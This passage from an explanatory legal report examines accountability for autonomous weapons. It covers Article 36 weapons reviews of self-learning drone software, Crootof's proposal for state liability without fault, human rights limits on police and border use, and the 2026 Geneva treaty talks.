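All these routes begin after someone has died, whereas a *weapons review* is a state's legal examination of a new weapon before it is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The United States carries out reviews under its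 own policy, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons adds approval by senior officials.

Article 36 leaves the method of reviewing weapons to each state, and governments seldom publish the results. Few of the treaty's more than 170 parties are known to have a regular review procedure. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that a draft text for the Geneva talks could be read as giving other safeguards less weight than states' existing obligations, including Article 36. A victim's family cannot challenge a bad review, but the review file could be good evidence of what officials knew.

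Lawyers designed legal reviews for weapons that stay the same, such as rifles. Lund's drone adjusts itself after every mission, so the one that attacked the lorry may have differed considerably from the one that passed review. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it, but treating every automatic adjustment as a modification would require a new review after every mission.

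To be 95 percent confident that a drone makes wrongful attacks less than 1 time in 200, reviewers need about 600 independent test attacks without a mistake. A drone with an error rate of exactly 1 in 200 would get through that many only about 5 percent of the time (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the software changes weekly, reviewers need another 600 tests every week, unless they can show that the change was too small to matter. They can simulate thousands of attacks on a computer, but only of the kinds that someone thought to include, and in this case no one had thought to include irrigation pipes.

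The simplest solution is to freeze the software, review that version, and let it learn only in the laboratory until the next review. The army would then adapt somewhat more slowly to enemy camouflage. Reviewers could instead approve limits in advance, such as the types of data the software may learn from and a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI medical devices plan updates in a similar way. Either method would also make responsibility easier to assign, because it would create a record of which version flew and who released it.

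It is unclear whether decision-support software needs a review at all. A program that lists targets is not obviously a weapon, but Article 36 also covers new means or methods of warfare, and an army that changes how it picks thousands of targets has arguably adopted a new method.

### Crootof's proposal for liability without fault

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that criminal law is the wrong way to assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do, because one could destroy a village or shoot down an airliner without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed making states pay for such serious violations of the law of war even if nobody was at fault, much as companies in many countries must pay for accidents with explosives.

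States have accepted something similar for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, however careful the launch was. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million.

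This would help the widow a great deal, because she would have to prove that the drone killed her family and that they were civilians, but not what Lund knew or why the software selected that target. The army would also have a financial reason to reduce errors, which it can do more easily than any victim can.

However, states might come to treat the payments under Crootof's proposal as a price for killing. At the rates in the Iran Air settlement, a state would pay $15 million for the deaths of 50 wage earners, a small fraction of the price of a modern fighter jet, and a rich army might simply budget for it. The proposal would leave criminal law in place, so a state could not buy permission to attack civilians deliberately, but the payments might do little to deter accidents.

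A more technical objection is that making states liable only for autonomous weapons could increase deaths. Lund's drones hit civilian vehicles half as often as human crews do. If the state had to pay for the drones' mistakes but not for its crews' reasonable mistakes, it would save money by using the crews, who are more dangerous to civilians. In a later article, *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposed that states pay for civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. That would remove the incentive to use crews, but states would have to pay much more and would be less likely to agree.

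Blycha and colleagues argue that people might stop using civilian AI agents if the law made whoever deploys them strictly liable without providing a practical way to manage or insure the risk. A state is less vulnerable to this problem because it can pay from taxes. The greater difficulty is still the lack of anywhere to bring a claim. A new duty to pay would do little for the widow unless states also created a commission to which she could apply, and the states with the most autonomous weapons would have the least reason to create one.

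### Police and border forces

The law of war is unusually permissive about killing. It allows a soldier to attack a sleeping enemy soldier because of which side he is on. Outside armed conflict, the law of war does not apply, and human rights law forbids police to kill a suspect because of his status. UN principles adopted in 1990 allow officers to use lethal force intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, normally after a warning. Recognising a face or a weapon would not be enough for a machine to meet this standard, because it would also have to judge whether the person was about to kill someone and whether anything less than lethal force would stop him.

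Families also have better access to courts. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing that they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control, but none of the three had a detonator on them. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life by the way it planned and controlled the operation. The same reasoning would apply to a police drone that fired because of a faulty watch list, since the court could find against the state without deciding whether the operator was to blame.

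East Germany also provides a precedent for automatic weapons at borders. It equipped parts of its western border with mines and with devices that fired when someone touched a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted three of its former leaders over the deaths of people who had tried to cross, and in 2001 the European Court of Human Rights found that the convictions had not breached their rights. The courts could hold the leaders responsible without needing to show that anyone had aimed at the victims, because the leaders had maintained a system meant to stop escapes at the cost of life.

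The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover police and border control, and classes many of their systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. An army's image-recognition program would therefore come under the Act if border guards used it to look for migrants. Governments may be tempted to describe such work as national security so that the Act does not apply.

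### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on what an agreement might contain. Their report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening the report. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability would matter to the farmer's widow, because records of what the drone detected and why it attacked could be her best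 evidence.

The experts did not say whether the agreement should be binding. That question went to a review conference of the convention, held from 16 to 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. They are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's president, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

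Supporters of a treaty argue that the technology is spreading faster than diplomats can work. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states formally proposed negotiations. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank would qualify, but a petrol station would not, even if it supplied an army. Under that rule, a drone like those sent to Zaporizhzhia could never lawfully choose a petrol station as its target.

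Opponents of binding rules argue that the existing law of war is enough because it already covers these weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel resisted such rules. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept.

The positions of some other states are less clear. WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists both among the countries that opposed a binding law. Estimates of overall support also vary. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that backed a treaty during the conference. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the group had earlier put general support for one at 130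 states. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN committee for a resolution calling for negotiations.

A binding treaty could close part of the gap in existing law. If it prohibited weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, launching one would itself be a breach, and a victim's government would not have to prove carelessness in a particular strike. But the proposals focus on which weapons armies may use, and a victim would still need somewhere to bring a claim. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed a line in an earlier draft stating that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. That would stop a government from blaming its software, but it does not specify which person is responsible.

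If the talks fail in 2028, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. Such a treaty would not bind the countries that stayed out, which would probably include the main users of autonomous weapons. It might still influence them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles.
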